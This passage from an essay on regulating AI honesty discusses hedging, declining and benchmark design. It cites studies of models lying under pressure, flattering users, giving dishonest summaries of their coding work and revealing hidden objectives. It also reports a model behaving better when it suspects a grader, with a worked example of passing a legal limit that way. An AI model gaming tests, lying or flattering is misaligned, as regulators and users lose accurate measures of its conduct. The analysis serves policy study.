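where each value is for one more unit of effort, and *k* is the effort lost on the unmeasured task for each unit gained on the measured one. In the competing case *k* is 0.5. If a unit of work is worth 4 on false statements and 10 on flattery, the formula gives 4 − 5 = −1, and the regulator does better not to reward either. When the tasks support each other, *k* is negative and the reward should be larger than the measured task alone would justify.

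This helps explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, but a builder rushing to finish a home kitchen could skimp on work the owner can't judge.

A regulator can also encourage unmeasured work by removing the reasons to neglect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict side work when an employee's main work is hard to assess. A ban on commissions would work the same way. No regulator can check every recommendation for bias, but a company that can't take the bank's $50 has less to gain from biasing any of them.

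Whether the parts of an AI company's work compete is partly a technical question. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studied models that became less honest when researchers trained them further on general-knowledge and medical questions. The researchers then restored most of the lost honesty without reducing performance on those questions, so the conflict between performance and honesty came from the usual way of training and was avoidable.

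### Declining and hedging

The easiest way for an assistant to make fewer false statements may be to say less. Suppose an assistant gets 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses at the other 40, and a quarter of its guesses are right, so it gives 70 correct answers and 30 false ones. If the law allows at most 10 false answers, the company could teach the assistant more facts, but it is easier to make it decline 27 of the guesses, which removes about 20 false answers and 7 correct ones.

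Users gain from this if the harm from a false answer is more than a third of the benefit from a correct one. That is surely true for questions about drug doses, though perhaps not for crossword clues.

The calculation assumes that the assistant can tell when it is guessing. If it declined questions at random, it would have to decline 67 to avoid 20 false answers, and would lose 47 correct ones.

Now suppose the law exempts hedged answers, those with a phrase such as "I think" or "this may be wrong". The assistant can hedge all 40 guesses, and none will count as false. If users understand that a hedged answer is right one time in four, they are better informed than before. But the company has no legal reason to hedge only the guesses, and if the assistant hedges everything, users can't tell the 60 answers it knows from the 40 it doesn't.

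| Company's response | Correct, no hedge | False, no hedge | Hedged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline 27 guesses | 63 | 10 | 0 | 27 |
| Hedge every guess | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Hedge every answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Models' hedges are already a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, and three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. Some of the questions lacked a detail needed to answer them, as when someone asks for the president's age without naming a country. The models gave 471 answers to such questions but stated an assumption or noted the missing detail in only 27. An exemption for hedges would therefore reward companies for adding hedges that users can't yet rely on.

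### Tests that reward guessing

AI companies have had a reason to prefer assistants that guess to ones that decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests work like school exams, where a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, the assistant in the example scores 70 if it guesses and 60 if it says it doesn't know.

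Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. If the assistant guesses, it gets 70 answers right and 30 wrong and scores 40. If it says "I don't know" instead of making its 40 guesses, it scores 60. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the assistant scores −200 if it guesses.

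This method would suit a regulator, who could ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the assistant declines more often as the penalty for wrong answers rises. An assistant that declined everything would score zero every time. The method works best for questions with one short answer, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

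The choice of measure strongly affects which current models look honest. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on subjects such as law, health and business, and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9%. A legal limit of 10 wrong answers in 100 would therefore ban the model with the best score.

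Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. For Fable 5.2, the figures above imply about 12 in 21, or 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The third lowest, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards. If such a model answered only 10 questions in 100 correctly, it could reach that rate by giving 7 wrong answers and declining the other 83 questions. A limit on the hallucination rate alone would favour models that answer few questions correctly and decline most of the rest.

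Which of the large models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If Gemini 4 Carbon answered 50 questions correctly, its rate would imply 2 wrong answers and a net score of 48, compared with Fable's 67. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Gemini would score 32 and Fable −29, unless Fable declined more often when told the penalty.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison of how well models decline to answer must hold fixed the share of questions they answer. A regulator could do this by requiring every assistant to answer, say, 80 out of 100 questions and letting the assistant choose which. In the example, the assistant would answer the 60 it knows and guess on 20 more, giving 15 false answers. To meet a limit of 10 false answers, it would have to learn more.

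Testers also have to decide which refusals count. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some scientific questions to prevent misuse, and in one set of tests another Claude model answered those questions for it. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, counting the refusals as failures cut the model's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 93% to 56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th. Because these refusals had nothing to do with doubt about the answers, a rule that required a minimum share of answers would need to treat them separately.

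### Do the parts of honesty improve together?

A narrow test does less damage if work on one kind of honesty improves the others. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it comes from comparing scores rather than from changing how a company trains its models.

Making a model more accurate does not by itself make it more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy by first finding out what a model believed and then putting it under pressure to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure. The paper also found that many earlier "honesty" tests had measured accuracy instead.

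Companies have since improved. Anthropic tests factual errors, false premises and lying under pressure separately, and an online summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with the best earlier Claude model on each test, Mythos Preview raised the share of correct answers on a set of factual questions from about 46% to 70%, and the score for handling questions with false premises from 76% to 80%. The honesty score on MASK stayed at 95.4%, which left little room for improvement.

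Other results suggest that a model can improve on one kind of honesty while getting worse on another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But another reader of the card commented on Hacker News' *System Card* page that Fable 5 made up facts more often than Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence, because the two comparisons use different older models and come from outside readers.

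A Stanford study took 50 well-known quirks of language models from earlier papers and tried the original prompts on 20 newer models. Губайловский, in the Russian press report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, says that nearly half the quirks had disappeared, after about 16 months on average, and that the newest models hardly ever invented references but sycophancy had grown. Invented references are easier to catch than flattery, so one would expect this result if companies fixed the faults that people could check. It doesn't prove that work on references came at the expense of work on sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models, however, found no growth in sycophancy.

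Even within sycophancy, results differ from test to test. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, which separately tests whether a model picks the user's side, mirrors their views, judges a text by its supposed author, or accepts delusions. The correlations between these tests were below 0.3, so results on one account for less than a tenth of the variation in results on another. An assistant could meet a limit on one form of sycophancy and do badly on the rest.

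*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a stronger link of 0.40 between its ratings for sycophancy and truthfulness. But one AI judge gave both ratings at the same time without checking any facts, and 94% of answers received the same truthfulness score. The judge may have lowered all of an answer's ratings because of a single flaw.

Studies that retrain models provide more direct evidence. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined how narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated areas. After training on medical data, 58% of models showed both this wider misbehaviour and a loss of truthfulness. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tried to spread honesty instead, by training models on simple mistakes followed by honest confessions. This made the models more likely to reveal hidden objectives, but the paper describes how honesty spreads from one kind of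 case to another as "mostly an open question".

Overcorrection is a further risk. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly on both factual errors and sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the two improvements can support each other, but it also noted a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. If a test only counted undeserved praise, an assistant could pass by finding fault with every business plan. The café owner would then learn as little from its criticism as from indiscriminate praise. A fair test needs to include some plans that deserve approval.

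Companies will find it harder to neglect one kind of honesty if they don't know which kinds the regulator will test. Suppose the regulator can test only two of six kinds each year and picks them at random. A company that ignored one kind would face a one-in-three chance of exposure each year, so a large enough penalty would make neglect unprofitable.

### A score depends on how and when the tester asks

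Small changes in a test question can change whether an assistant meets a legal standard. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing a user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changed how sycophantic the models appeared. In another study it cites, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. A regulator could fix the format in advance, but companies could then train their assistants for that format.

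The test also has to distinguish giving in to pressure from accepting a valid correction. In SycEval, a benchmark described in *PARROT*, models often changed their answers when users objected, but most of the changes were from wrong to right. A simple limit on changed answers would train assistants to keep wrong answers even when users correct them.

Scores also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. When the researchers repeated one test two months later through the same API, the behaviour had completely reversed. A certificate based on the first test would have described behaviour the product no longer showed, and customers might have had no sign that anything had changed.

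A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to the comment on Hacker News, Fable 5 sometimes changed its behaviour to satisfy a grader it suspected was there. Suppose an assistant makes false statements in 2% of answers when it recognises a test and in 12% otherwise, and it recognises four out of five test questions. Its measured rate is 4%, so it passes a legal limit of 5%, even though ordinary users get false statements in 12% of answers.

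Setting a stricter limit would not solve this, because the gap between tests and ordinary use could differ between companies. The regulator would have to make its questions look like ordinary ones and send them, without warning the company, to the product customers use. It would also need to check samples of real conversations, with users' consent, to see how well the test predicts honesty in them.

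### How carmakers passed their emissions tests

European car regulation shows how far test results can differ from ordinary use. Before 2007, no European rule depended directly on a car's fuel consumption rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, measured by the same laboratory test that produced the fuel ratings. Carmakers that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

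Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' laboratory ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over about 12 years. For cars built before 2007, the gap between rated and actual fuel use was small and fairly stable. By the 2014 models it had grown to more than 50% on average, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use over 7.5. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false.

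Carmakers paid the laboratories that tested their cars. The rules also let carmakers remove optional equipment and wing mirrors, tape over the seams, overinflate the tyres, and tune engines to the exact series of speeds in the test.

The public bore much of the cost. At $40 per ton of carbon, Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. Car buyers did better. In simulations, gaming kept down the prices of the cars they wanted, while honest compliance would have pushed them towards cars they liked less. This benefit was around ten times the loss from choosing cars by misleading ratings, across a wide range of assumptions. The published version of the study, from 2021, reaches the same conclusion.

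The result for buyers may not carry over to AI assistants. The car rules were mainly meant to protect people from other people's emissions, while an honesty standard would mostly protect the assistant's own users. If a company faked its score for false statements, those users would keep getting the bad advice the law was meant to remove. Flattery is closer to the car case. Many users like it and it may harm other people, so users might not complain if a company passed the test and went on flattering them.

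Today's benchmarks may become less reliable if large penalties depend on them. The car test informed buyers for a decade before anyone attached large penalties to it. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the EU's policy then roughly tripled what a single carmaker could gain by gaming the test while its rivals were honest. Artificial Analysis finds that AI models do almost equally well on its public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models, which suggests that companies have not trained heavily on the public ones. They would have a much stronger reason to do so if a failing score kept a product off the market.

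### Who decides what is true?

Someone has to write the answer key for a test of false statements. This is easy for a refund rule but hard for a question on which experts disagree, such as whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. A government that wrote the key could make its own opinion the only safe answer, a risk that China's accuracy rules already carry. Companies might then avoid the subject or repeat the official view more firmly than the law required.

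A rule against lying needs less judgement. A tester can ask an assistant about the minimum wage in neutral terms, then ask again as a union organiser and as a restaurant owner. If the assistant gives each of them the conclusion they want, it fails the test, regardless of who is right about the economics. The paired test for hidden commissions also compares the assistant's answers only with each other.

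A model that has become more honest can be hard to distinguish from one that has adopted different values. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) looks for ways to get censored Chinese models to reveal what they know but conceal. One method was to train Qwen3, an Alibaba model, on examples of honest answers. Training it on some ordinary chat examples with no special focus on honesty also produced high honesty scores, but a version of the same examples written by the Chinese model DeepSeek had little effect. The researchers therefore suspect that the original examples may have led the model to adopt "non-Chinese values".

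Supporters of truth standards reply that most false statements in everyday use concern uncontested subjects such as fares, doses, dates and the contents of documents. Courts already rule on such facts in fraud and misleading advertising cases. Where experts disagree, an assistant can describe the disagreement. A standard could then penalise it for claiming more certainty than the evidence supports, without deciding which experts are right.

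They can also point out that AI companies already decide what assistants treat as true by choosing the training examples and writing the answer keys, usually in private. A public standard would at least let outsiders see those choices and object to them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact is building a benchmark of AI answers that anyone can inspect, as it explains in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. A regulator that relied on several such bodies would be harder to capture than one that wrote its own answer key, although the government would still choose which bodies to trust.

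Their best argument may be that a ban on lying doesn't cover negligent falsehoods. If the travel assistant wrongly promises a refund because it assumed the ticket was refundable, as most are, and didn't check the fare rules, it passes a test for lying because it said what it believed. A truth standard would still count the promise against it.
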